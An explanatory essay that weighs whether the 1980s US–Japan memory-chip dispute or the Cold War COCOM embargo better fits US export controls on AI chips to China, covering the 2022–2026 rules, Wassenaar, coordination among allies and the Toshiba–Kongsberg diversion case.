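# COCOM and the US–Japan chip dispute as precedents for US AI chip controls on China

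## The aim of the controls: denying an adversary or winning a trade dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and to the machinery for making those chips. Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences.

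People looking for a precedent usually choose either the US–Japan dispute over memory chips in the 1980s or COCOM, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. The first was a trade dispute, a conflict over prices, subsidies and market access in which each side still wanted to sell to the other. COCOM's aim was technology denial, which means keeping a rival from obtaining a technology because of what the rival could do with it, even when the sale would be profitable. The choice of precedent affects how anyone should judge the policy, because a rise in American chip sales to China is a success if the aim is to win a trade dispute but a failure if the aim is denial.

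Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and other firms first built to draw images for video games. Drawing a scene and running a neural network both require a vast number of small, independent calculations, and a GPU does thousands of them at once. Large models need thousands of GPUs working together, so performance depends on how fast each chip calculates, how quickly its memory supplies data, and how quickly it exchanges results with other chips. American rules have limited each of these at different times.

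The chips are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. A data-centre GPU that runs a shopping assistant can, unaltered, run software that picks out targets in satellite images or searches for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. An inspector cannot tell from the chip what it will be used for. Knowing the buyer helps only a little, since a commercial firm can train a model and hand it to an army as a file.

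### The American rules since 2022

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the aim three weeks before the first rule, when he said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. It had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead.

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips at high speed, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also covered the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical but had slower links that fell below the limit. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the link-speed test with limits on total processing power and on processing power per unit of chip area, which also covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly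 but has plenty of fast memory. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip, and to more chipmaking tools. It also added about 140 organisations to those whose purchases need a licence.

The rules had only tightened until mid-2025. In April of that year the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 as well, but it reversed that decision about three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review H200 applications one by one. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Washington approved sales to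 ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The arrangement also put a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way from a factory in Taiwan to China.

In July 2026 the Commerce official in charge of export controls told Congress that chip shipments so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then, Chinese restrictions were increasingly the obstacle. Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, approving them case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive,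 Colette Kress, gave no reason. According to AsiaOne, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter.

So in December 2026 the US has a policy of selling the H200 to China, but almost none have been sold. Meanwhile, other rules have tightened. Since November 19, American controls have also covered Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day and left the chip dispute unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

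### The dispute with Japan

The 1980s dispute was mostly about DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the standard working memory of a computer. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown, 2020), which covers both Japan and China, cites research finding that a DRAM maker's cost per chip fell by about 20% each time its cumulative output doubled. A company that sold a great deal early, even at a loss, would therefore end up with lower costs than its rivals. This is why American firms were so alarmed by dumping, the sale of goods abroad below cost or below the price at home.

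American imports of Japanese chips nearly doubled every year from 1981 to 1984. Japanese chipmakers tended to be large electronics companies with a bank in the same corporate family, so they could keep building factories through a slump when smaller American firms could not borrow. The slump came in 1985. That June, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a lobby founded by Intel and four other firms, filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US government to retaliate against unfair foreign practices. Its main complaint was about access to the Japanese market, where American firms still had a share of little more than 10% even though Japan had removed its quotas and cut its tariffs. The association also accused Japan's government of encouraging dumping in the United States and other countries.

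Three dumping cases over memory chips followed. Micron brought one, and Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor brought another. The Reagan administration opened the third itself, which was unusual. In all three, American officials found that Japanese firms had injured American producers by dumping chips. The United States would impose heavy duties on the chips unless the two governments made a deal.

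The United States and Japan reached the Semiconductor Trade Agreement in July 1986. The United States suspended the dumping cases, and in return each Japanese firm agreed not to sell in America below a minimum price, which the Commerce Department calculated from that firm's own costs. Japan's government also promised to stop dumping in third countries. In a vaguely worded secret side letter, it acknowledged that the American industry expected to reach 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

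Neither promise produced quick results. Japanese firms kept selling cheaply in third markets, and Japanese buyers were slow to switch to American chips. In April 1987 the Reagan administration imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. Of this, $135 million was for the dumping and $165 million for the lack of market access. The goods made up less than 0.4% of what Americans bought from Japan in a year, but the tariffs led Japan's government to press its firms to cut output. The dumping eased, and Washington lifted part of the tariffs by November. The tariffs tied to market access stayed until 1991, when the American share of the Japanese market was close to 20%.

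The results suited neither government. Prices rose, which hurt American computer makers. Some Japanese chipmakers put the extra profit into research and new factories, so for a time the agreement strengthened the firms it was supposed to restrain. Most American firms had already left the DRAM business and did not come back. South Korean firms, led by Samsung, took advantage, and their country's share of American chip imports rose from roughly 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989. Japanese companies still dominated the world chip industry in 1990, but by the early 2000s four firms held 80% of the DRAM market, none of them Japanese. In 2020, by Bown's count, no Japanese company was among the ten largest chip firms of any kind.

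The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025) that the United States pulled ahead through open competition and a readiness to rearrange its supply chains as technology changed, rather than by using pressure to break a rival industry. In Frey's account, tariffs played little part. A companion essay, *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), describes how American antitrust officials pushed IBM into selling its software separately from its machines and broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly shortly before the commercial internet arrived. Both moves left room for newcomers such as Microsoft. Close coordination helped Japan's corporate groups excel at refining existing products, and about two thirds of Japanese research spending went on better processes. But the same coordination kept new firms out when the money moved from hardware to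 software.

This argument is persuasive about the computer industry as a whole, but less so about memory chips, which were what the two governments were fighting over. The winners there were Samsung and Hyundai, which were conglomerates rather than start-ups, and in the 2000s state-owned Korean banks bailed out Hyundai's successor, Hynix. Dynamism explains why losing DRAM mattered so little to the United States, but not who won the DRAM market. A defender of the 1986 agreement could also point to Micron, which brought the first dumping case, survived, and is now one of the world's main memory makers, though it is hard to say how much of that it owes to the price floors. Still, nothing in the record suggests that the agreement itself brought down Japan's memory makers, so the episode does not prove that Washington can cripple a foreign chip industry.

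### The case for COCOM

From 1949–50 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to agree on what not to sell to communist states. Its lists included weapons technology and a lot of dual-use equipment, such as computers, telecommunications gear and machine tools.

The argument for COCOM as the better precedent starts with the difference between Japan and China. Japan was a treaty ally that hosted American troops and belonged to COCOM. Washington complained that Japan sold too many chips too cheaply and bought too few. It asked Japan to raise its prices and open its market, and a side letter included a market-share figure by which to measure success. China is a military rival, and the chip controls are mainly a refusal to sell. No share of the Chinese market would resolve Washington's worry about how the chips would be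 used there.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, call the Soviet and Chinese cases "strikingly similar" because the United States again faces an emerging peer that wants to revise the international order, again leads in military technology, and again cannot keep that lead through export controls without help from other suppliers. They do not present COCOM as a success to copy, since most of their article is about how badly such regimes hold up over time. They also stress that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is central to the world economy. These differences affect how hard the controls are to sustain, but Lind and Mastanduno still find the aim of the controls alike in both cases.

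Denial under COCOM was never as narrow as its supporters said. Members meant to block military technology and let ordinary trade continue, but a modern army draws on the civilian economy. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a study on which the Pentagon based its list of critical technologies, argued for controlling know-how rather than finished products. It recommended controls on computers even in commercial use, on the ground that widespread computing improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The case for controlling AI chips uses similar reasoning. Damage to China's civilian economy therefore does not, on its own, show that the aim of the controls is commercial. Cold War denial also damaged civilian economies, and at times of high alarm some American officials wanted it to.

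Bown's evidence about the chip industry supports the same conclusion. In the 1980s American chipmakers started the dispute with Japan and the government followed, although American firms that made chipmaking equipment opposed the 1985 petition because Japanese orders were keeping them in business. With China, the government acted first, and the industry opposed both the tariffs of 2018 and the export controls that Washington began to aim at the telecoms company Huawei in 2019. More than a third of the industry's revenue came from sales to companies in China, so it had good reason to object. Bown was writing two years before the first AI chip rule, but the pattern held. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, the largest American chipmaker, lobbied for months to get the H200 released for sale to China. He would be unlikely to put so much effort into removing the controls if their purpose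 were to enrich American chipmakers.

Bown also shows a limit to that argument, which is that the United States has been running a trade dispute with China alongside a denial policy, often on the same products. The 2018 tariffs were an old-style trade measure, based on complaints about unfair Chinese practices and brought under Section 301, which the chipmakers had used in 1985. COCOM is the better match for the export controls, but they are only part of the conflict.

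### Where security and commerce mix

The contrast between an ally in a trade dispute and an enemy under embargo may also be too neat even for the 1980s. *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (Daniels and Krige, 2022) argues that American fears of the Soviets acquiring Western technology and of Japan outcompeting American manufacturers merged in that decade. A good deal of evidence supports this. In 1986 the Japanese firm Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, one of Silicon Valley's founding companies. Senior officials objected that American weapons would come to depend on a Japanese supplier, and Fujitsu withdrew the following March. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company with French roots, whose ownership had caused no comparable alarm. In the same spring as the chip tariffs, news broke that a subsidiary of Toshiba, one of Japan's big chipmakers,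 had sold forbidden machine tools to the Soviet Union. Congress was angry at Toshiba over both the sale and the chip dispute.

Security language does not prove that a conflict is about security. In the chip dispute with Japan, US officials worried that the United States would have to buy its chips there, and nobody proposed to stop Japan from having advanced chips of its own. Officials can describe the fear of depending on a supplier and the fear of arming an enemy in the same terms, and even fund their responses from the same budget line, but the two fears lead to different policies. Fear of dependence leads to subsidies and blocked takeovers, and only fear of arming an enemy leads to an embargo.

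*What the 1980s 'Japan Panic' Tells Us About Today's 'China Threat'* (Daum 2026) compares how Americans talked about Japan in the 1980s with how they talk about China now. It quotes the columnist Jack Anderson, who warned in 1988 of a state-directed Japanese plan for the economic conquest of America, in words that read like current commentary on China. The similarity is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence, since Americans have mistaken a strong competitor for a conqueror before and could do so again. It cannot settle whether they are doing so now, because people might use the same overheated language about a harmless rival and a dangerous one. Daum grants that the two countries are hugely different. One difference is China's armed forces, and the case for denying China chips rests on them rather than on the rhetoric.

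Washington's own conduct since mid-2025 is the most serious difficulty for the COCOM comparison. When the administration let the H20 back into China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a bargain for rare-earth magnets that American factories needed. The next month the administration demanded 15% of the revenue from certain Nvidia and AMD sales to China, which Frey criticises as arbitrary deal-making. The H200 followed, with a 25% tariff. Minerals are still part of the bargaining. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after that month's American chip rule, and later suspended the ban. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) noted that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026 and that Beijing was threatening to retaliate for the newest controls.

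The government's share of chip revenue does more damage than the minerals deal to the claim that the controls are meant to deny China chips. Governments also bargained with export controls during the Cold War, and Lind and Mastanduno list the use of controls as a general tool of foreign policy among the reasons COCOM's lists grew. A state that gives up some chips to get minerals for its own weapons and factories may be trading one security interest for another. The revenue share is harder to explain this way, because taking a quarter of an H200's value does not make the chip any less dangerous in Chinese hands. If the chip is safe to sell, there was no security case for withholding it. A fee makes sense only if the licence is a valuable asset that the government owns, which is a commercial rationale.

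Huang and others have also made a strategic case for selling, apart from the fee. They argue that sales preserve American leverage because Chinese companies that rely on American chips will be slower to build their own. Beijing seems to agree, since it is the one keeping the H200s in Hong Kong. As in 1985, American chips are unable to get into an Asian market. But this time Washington has not threatened tariffs to force them in, and many there would be pleased if the chips never arrived.

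Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) treats this as a choice the United States has yet to make, and estimates how each option would affect the American lead in computing power. In one scenario, Trump strikes deals and Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. The computing power installed in the United States is then seven times what Chinese firms can use in 2027. By 2030 the ratio falls to five, or to three if China's own chip production goes well. In the other scenario, Washington withdraws the H200 licences and strictly enforces the rules against smuggling and remote access. The ratio is then twelve in 2027, and by 2030 it is seventeen if Chinese production disappoints but only five if it succeeds. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that strict denial would add a lot to the American lead if Chinese chip production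 disappoints and fairly little if it succeeds.

Rhodium's analysts think a muddled mix of the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House keep the administration from committing to either. They expect Beijing to keep replacing American chips whichever policy Washington favors.

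## The coalition: COCOM, Wassenaar and today's chip suppliers

Export controls need the cooperation of more governments than the two that made the 1986 chip agreement, because a buyer refused by one supplier can go to another. American firms lead in chip design, but the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other tools that chip factories need. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea run many of the factories. The American controls on China depend on these companies and their governments, much as COCOM depended on its members for more than forty years.

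### How COCOM worked

COCOM grew out of postwar talks among the United States, Britain and France. It started work in January 1950 with seven members, had fifteen by 1953, and ended with seventeen, including most of NATO, Japan and Australia. The members signed no treaty, and in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, doubted that they had ever put their agreement in writing. No member was legally bound by COCOM's decisions, and COCOM's secrecy suited governments whose voters or laws might have objected to those decisions.

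COCOM delegates met in Paris and kept three secret lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which included jet engines and air traffic control equipment. Members agreed not to sell most of the sensitive items on it. They could sell some others up to a quota, and any amount of the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, fell to 118 by 1958, and stood at 149 in 1976.

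A government that wanted to allow the sale of something on the embargo list had to ask the other COCOM members for an exception. Suppose that in 1977 a French firm had a Soviet customer for a listed computer. The French government would send the request to COCOM, where delegates took up such cases once a week, and each member government would review it at home. In Washington, the State Department would put it to a working group of officials from the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, advised by the CIA. The group would look at the computer's specifications, who would use it and for what, and whether the Soviets could buy something similar from a country outside COCOM. If the group disagreed, the case would go to more senior officials.

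COCOM's rules gave members 18 days to decide, with an automatic extension of two weeks. After that, the French could extend the deadline by a week at a time. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member, and congressional auditors found that some American officials had never heard of them. Any member could block the exception by objecting. If nobody objected, the French government would issue the licence, since COCOM could not. If the computer had come from the United States under an American licence, the firm would also need the US Commerce Department's permission to resell it.

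Members approved most requests for exceptions. They rejected 31 of the 1,087 they considered in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts the number of exceptions during détente in the thousands each year, but the Office of Technology Assessment's figures are lower, with a peak in 1975, when members approved 1,646 of 1,798 requests. About half the requests in a typical year came from the United States, which had the strictest national controls but also the computers that Soviet buyers most wanted.

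A government could override a refusal by declaring that its national interest required the sale. A State Department official estimated this had happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. Governments more often kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

Because of the Korean War, COCOM's members for a time placed stricter controls on China and North Korea than on the Soviet Union, through a sister committee, ChinCom, that they set up during the war. They dropped the difference in 1957, four years after the armistice. By the late 1970s, West German and French officials worried instead that their allies would start treating China more leniently than the Soviet Union, which the Germans thought might break COCOM up.

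### What held the members together

American aid was a major reason allies cooperated with COCOM in its early years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold forbidden goods to the communist states. Washington never carried out the threat. When an ally wanted to make a forbidden sale, an approved COCOM exception gave the president grounds for letting the aid continue.

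By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet COCOM lasted almost another forty years. Fear of the Soviet Union is the most obvious reason. The members belonged to military alliances against it, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reinforced their fear. They also had fairly little trade to lose, because trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10% of their total. COCOM also gave some members a convenient excuse. If Moscow or Beijing pressed Japan for ships or machinery with military uses, Tokyo could point to the list and blame its allies.

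The members still quarrelled. Washington wanted longer lists than the Europeans did, and each side suspected the other of using security as a cover for business. American executives told the Office of Technology Assessment that French, German and Japanese firms were evading the rules, though their evidence was mostly anecdotal. French officials thought that members blocked each other's sales until their own firms could make the same product. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He changed his mind the following April, but the contract went to a French company. West German officials found the reversal bewildering, and objected to Washington making licences depend on how the Soviet Union treated its dissidents.

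The worst quarrel was over a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies as well. The sanctions were extraterritorial, meaning that they restricted sales by foreign firms from foreign soil. European governments had accepted the COCOM list, which they had helped to write, but they objected to Washington adding to it unilaterally. They called the sanctions illegal and told their firms to honour their Soviet contracts. Margaret Thatcher, a close ally of Reagan, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend." The sanctions did little harm to the Soviet Union.

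### From COCOM to Wassenaar

The Soviet collapse removed COCOM's target. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the seventeen members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed to keep their controls in place in the meantime. They disbanded COCOM in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996.

Under COCOM, any member could veto changes to the control list or exceptions for another member's exports. Wassenaar kept the veto over the list but lets the exporting country make every licensing decision. It also has no named target. Russia is one of its 42 members, and China has never joined. Russia can therefore stop Wassenaar from listing a new technology, but the United States has no formal way to stop another member from selling a listed one to China.

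Russia has used its position since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes progress at Wassenaar as effectively stalled, which is slightly too strong because members still agree on less contentious goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to several entries, including those for lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, but mentions none for chips or quantum computers.

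The other members cannot expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion and Russia would have to vote for its own removal, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Instead, like-minded members have started to adopt the blocked controls at home. France, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Japan all did so in 2024. That September, the United States created a licence exemption for exports of certain technologies, such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, to countries with equivalent controls. According to the CSIS analysis, published shortly before that year's Wassenaar plenary, eleven countries had already adopted or announced such controls.

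The European Union has since gone further by adding to its control list extra items that member states have committed to control as members of Wassenaar, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes the latest additions, which include equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced lithography, machines for cleaning single wafers, and some advanced computing chips. They took effect on November 20, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters.

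This gives the United States and its allies something close to a common list without Russia. But a listing only requires the exporter to apply for a licence. The Dutch government can still approve a sale to China that Washington would refuse, whereas under COCOM's rules Washington could have blocked it.

### Pressure in place of consent

Washington has tried to make up for this by bargaining with the main suppliers one at a time. It persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, and in 2025 the Trump administration began pressing both to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from servicing machines already in China. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to the original limits only "under significant duress." Japan balked when Washington wanted to include chemicals, a major Japanese export. Japan has continued to tighten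 its rules on tools, and a Shenzhen government trade bulletin (August 2026) noted new Japanese restrictions on exports of chipmaking equipment.

South Korean and Taiwanese companies had built large chip factories in China, so strict enforcement would have hurt firms whose cooperation Washington needed. The Biden administration therefore gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to supply those factories with restricted technology, though not the most advanced. When Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025, South Korea had not passed its own chip controls, but its firms were following the American ones.

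The foreign direct product rule gave them good reason to. It extends American export controls to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. The rule dates from 1959, but it reaches unusually far in the chip industry because almost every advanced factory uses some American tools or design software. The Biden administration expanded it several times. Under the December 2024 version, as Rhodium Group's analysts read it, a single American chip in the equipment of a foreign toolmaker's factory could let Washington claim authority over the tools made there. None of America's partners has a comparable rule.

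This is the same kind of power that Reagan tried to use over the pipeline, and so far it has worked better, probably partly because a chip company that lost access to American technology could not get it elsewhere. Several European governments also resisted together in 1982, whereas today each government has mostly dealt with Washington alone. In form, the process looks more like the 1986 chip agreement, which Japan also negotiated by itself under threat of penalties, than like COCOM. But Washington now wants its partners to give up sales to a third country, and offers them little in return.

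Separate deals also leave gaps in time between countries' controls. COCOM's decisions applied to all its members at once, but Washington announced its chip controls months before its partners followed. Chinese firms used the interval to stock up on foreign tools and materials. Over a longer period, heavy use of the foreign direct product rule gives companies, including ASML and its competitors, a reason to stop buying American parts. In the satellite industry, the American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005 as foreign firms stopped using American components to escape US export rules. Replacing American technology in a chip factory would be much harder.

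### What the allies stand to lose

China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so restricting exports to it costs them far more than COCOM's restrictions cost its members. The chairman of SK Hynix has said the company would not recover from losing the Chinese market. The allies also disagree about the threat China poses. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has been building up its military. South Korea and Taiwan are even closer to China, but they worry about provoking Beijing or getting caught in a war between China and the United States. The Netherlands and Germany are far from China, and their main concern about it is its support for Russia.

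The Soviet Union had gas to sell, but China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and rare earths, which go into chips, batteries, magnets and weapons. China has told South Korea that it may cut off rare earths if Korean firms use them in equipment for American military contractors. In January 2026 it banned all exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to anyone else who would use them to strengthen that military. Jiang, Xiong and Shi (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, see the ban as part of a trend towards controls aimed at particular countries.

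In February China's Commerce Ministry blacklisted 20 Japanese organisations, including several Mitsubishi Heavy Industries subsidiaries. The text of the order, as published by NetEase (2026), also forbids foreigners to pass them dual-use goods of Chinese origin, so China now uses extraterritorial controls as well. The ministry blacklisted another 20 Japanese organisations in June with Announcement No. 27 (2026), and a Shenzhen trade bulletin from early August (2026) reported that China had blacklisted 14 organisations in the European Union in July. China gave Japan's military strength as the reason for the Japanese listings, so these orders are not direct evidence of retaliation for the chip controls, but they do show the Dutch and Japanese governments what retaliation could look like.

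China has also moved to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three are in AI, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing, while twelve are in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries took comments until November 15, but exporters had to start registering transfers of these technologies immediately.

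The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require licences for the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it also covers methods for designing AI chips with stacked or closely packed components. A ministry spokesman told Xie and Huang of Xinhua (2026) that Chinese companies could still sell access to restricted models through apps and online services. Installing such a model on a customer's own computers abroad would count as an export. Technology already released as open source would stay outside the controls.

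The spokesman said the measure was not aimed at any country. In a separate question-and-answer session carried by CCTV News (2026), the ministry compared it to the controls that other major economies already impose. The comparison is fair because the draft, like COCOM's industrial list, is meant to separate dangerous know-how from ordinary commerce and, like Wassenaar's list, has no named target. But it threatens the chip coalition much less than losing Chinese minerals or access to the Chinese market would, since a company such as a Dutch toolmaker can manage without Chinese AI agents.

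### Proposals for a new COCOM

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two American specialists in export controls, have called for a formal successor to COCOM, which they call "COCOM's daughter." They were encouraged by how quickly the advanced democracies coordinated controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. The new body would restrict exports to Russia, China and other authoritarian states, and address human rights abuses and supply chain security. Lind and Mastanduno accept that a standing organisation could make national rules more consistent and improve enforcement, but they oppose one because joining would force governments that depend on both Washington and Beijing to choose between them in public. South Korea might refuse, and the United States might feel it had to punish an ally. Lind and Mastanduno also expect that such a broad mandate would tempt Washington to use the body for every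 quarrel with China, which would make agreement harder to keep.

COCOM's history supports the argument for keeping coordination informal. In 1979, West German officials predicted that COCOM would collapse if its members tried to make it official, because France would not acknowledge it in public. The argument that a formal body would force members to choose sides is less convincing, because the Dutch had to choose anyway when Washington approached them about ASML, and they did so without the political cover of a joint decision.

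A small, quiet group would avoid some of these problems. The CSIS analysis mentions "mini-regimes" that would include South Korea and the Netherlands. For chipmaking tools, only a handful of governments would need to join, and they could announce controls on the same day and agree on which sales to refuse. But if the group copied COCOM's rules, the United States would also need the other members' approval for its own exceptions. The Netherlands and Japan, which have given up sales of chipmaking tools to China at Washington's request, could then have vetoed the sale of H200s to Alibaba.

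## Leaks: the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale and chip diversion today

A company can break an export control that its own government helped write. Companies usually do this by diversion, moving a controlled good to a forbidden user through false papers, front companies or third countries. The most notorious Cold War case involved Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms and computer maker owned by the Norwegian state. In the early 1980s they sold the Soviet Union equipment for cutting ship propellers, and each misled its own government about what it was selling.

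### The sale

The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian study, Tekmashimport approached a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, in autumn 1979 and asked it to find a maker of computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, which sent a negotiator to Moscow. Export officials were already watching Wako Koeki because it traded with Vietnam, so the much larger trading house C. Itoh, Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, took over the order.

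The Soviets wanted Kongsberg to supply the controllers, the computers that steer the cutting tool. Their reasons are unclear, though Kongsberg had recently made its first big delivery to a Soviet customer. They also insisted that both firms supply better equipment than COCOM allowed, and both agreed.

The parties signed their contracts in 1981. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price of the four milling machines at $17.4 million, and Wicken puts Kongsberg's share of the business at about $2 million. Each machine was two storeys high and could shape a propeller at least nine metres across. Wicken gives the weight as 100 to 120 tonnes. King's College London gives it as 220,000 kilograms, which is probably a mistake for pounds, since 220,000 pounds is almost exactly 100 tonnes.

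The sale was illegal because the machines' controllers handled nine axes at once, and COCOM's rules allowed only two. Each axis is a separate direction in which a machine can move or turn the tool or the metal. A propeller blade is twisted, curved and uneven in thickness. A machine that controls many axes together can cut this shape smoothly, while a simpler one leaves ridges that someone has to grind away by hand.

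Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Wrubel notes in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) that this model did not appear in the company's sales brochures. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were the permitted two-axis version. Nobody checked the shipments against the export documents. According to Wicken, no Western customs service, including the American one, was equipped to do so, and governments relied on companies to police themselves.

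The machines reached the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984, and two were installed by December 1983. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install them, and Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to check the goods. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine also agreed to sell four smaller five-axis milling machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million. These four were running by late 1984.

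Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed none of this until 1985. Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, who had lost his job, allegedly threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba Machine paid him. When it refused, he wrote to COCOM in December 1985. Pentagon officials said instead that they had deduced the sale from a series of clues, which in one version included quieter Soviet submarines. American officials told Norway in January 1987 and in April pressed Japan to reopen its own inquiry. A Detroit newspaper published the story later that month.

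### Did the sale make Soviet submarines quiet?

A submarine's propeller makes noise in two main ways. The first is cavitation. As a blade pushes through the water, the pressure on one side drops, and if it drops far enough, the water turns into bubbles of vapour, which collapse noisily. A smooth, accurately curved blade can turn faster before this starts. The second is that the submarine's fins and other fittings leave uneven water in its wake, and each blade gives off a pulse of sound as it cuts through. Together the pulses make a steady tone that a listener can recognise. Curved, swept-back blades enter the uneven water more gradually, which softens the pulse, but they are harder to make. Wrubel quotes the acoustics expert Ira Dyer, who said that one watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar could be heard off Virginia.

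The Soviet navy learned from John Walker, an American naval officer who had been selling secrets to the KGB since the late 1960s, how much its submarines' propeller noise exposed them. According to Wrubel, this led Soviet buyers to seek Western machine tools. One Pentagon official estimated that the Toshiba machines advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale, but from only 10 miles away after it.

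The dates are inconsistent with the sale being the main cause of quieter Soviet submarines. The Victor III class, which was much quieter than earlier Soviet attack submarines, entered service in 1978, before Tekmashimport approached anyone in Japan. The first submarines of the Mike and Sierra classes were launched in 1983, and the first Akula in July 1984. Wrubel reports that all three of these classes were 100 times quieter than older Soviet boats, and lists them as advances the Soviets made on their own.

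Much of a submarine's quieting comes from the design of its hull and machinery, which is fixed years before launch. Pumps, turbines and gears shake the hull, which passes the vibration into the sea. Soviet designers reduced this by mounting machinery on flexible platforms and covering hulls with rubber tiles, neither of which required a Japanese milling machine. Walker's information could have encouraged all of this work even if Toshiba had sold nothing.

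American officials were also unsure which machines had cut the submarine propellers. They first blamed the nine-axis machines, but by June 1987 they thought the Soviets had used the five-axis machines for submarines and the larger nine-axis machines for aircraft carriers. The timing then fit their case even less well, because the five-axis machines were ordered only in 1983. The machines could still have mattered for later submarines and for older ones refitted with new propellers. They plausibly helped the Soviets make good propellers faster and more consistently, but the quieting had begun without them, and nobody has shown how much they added.

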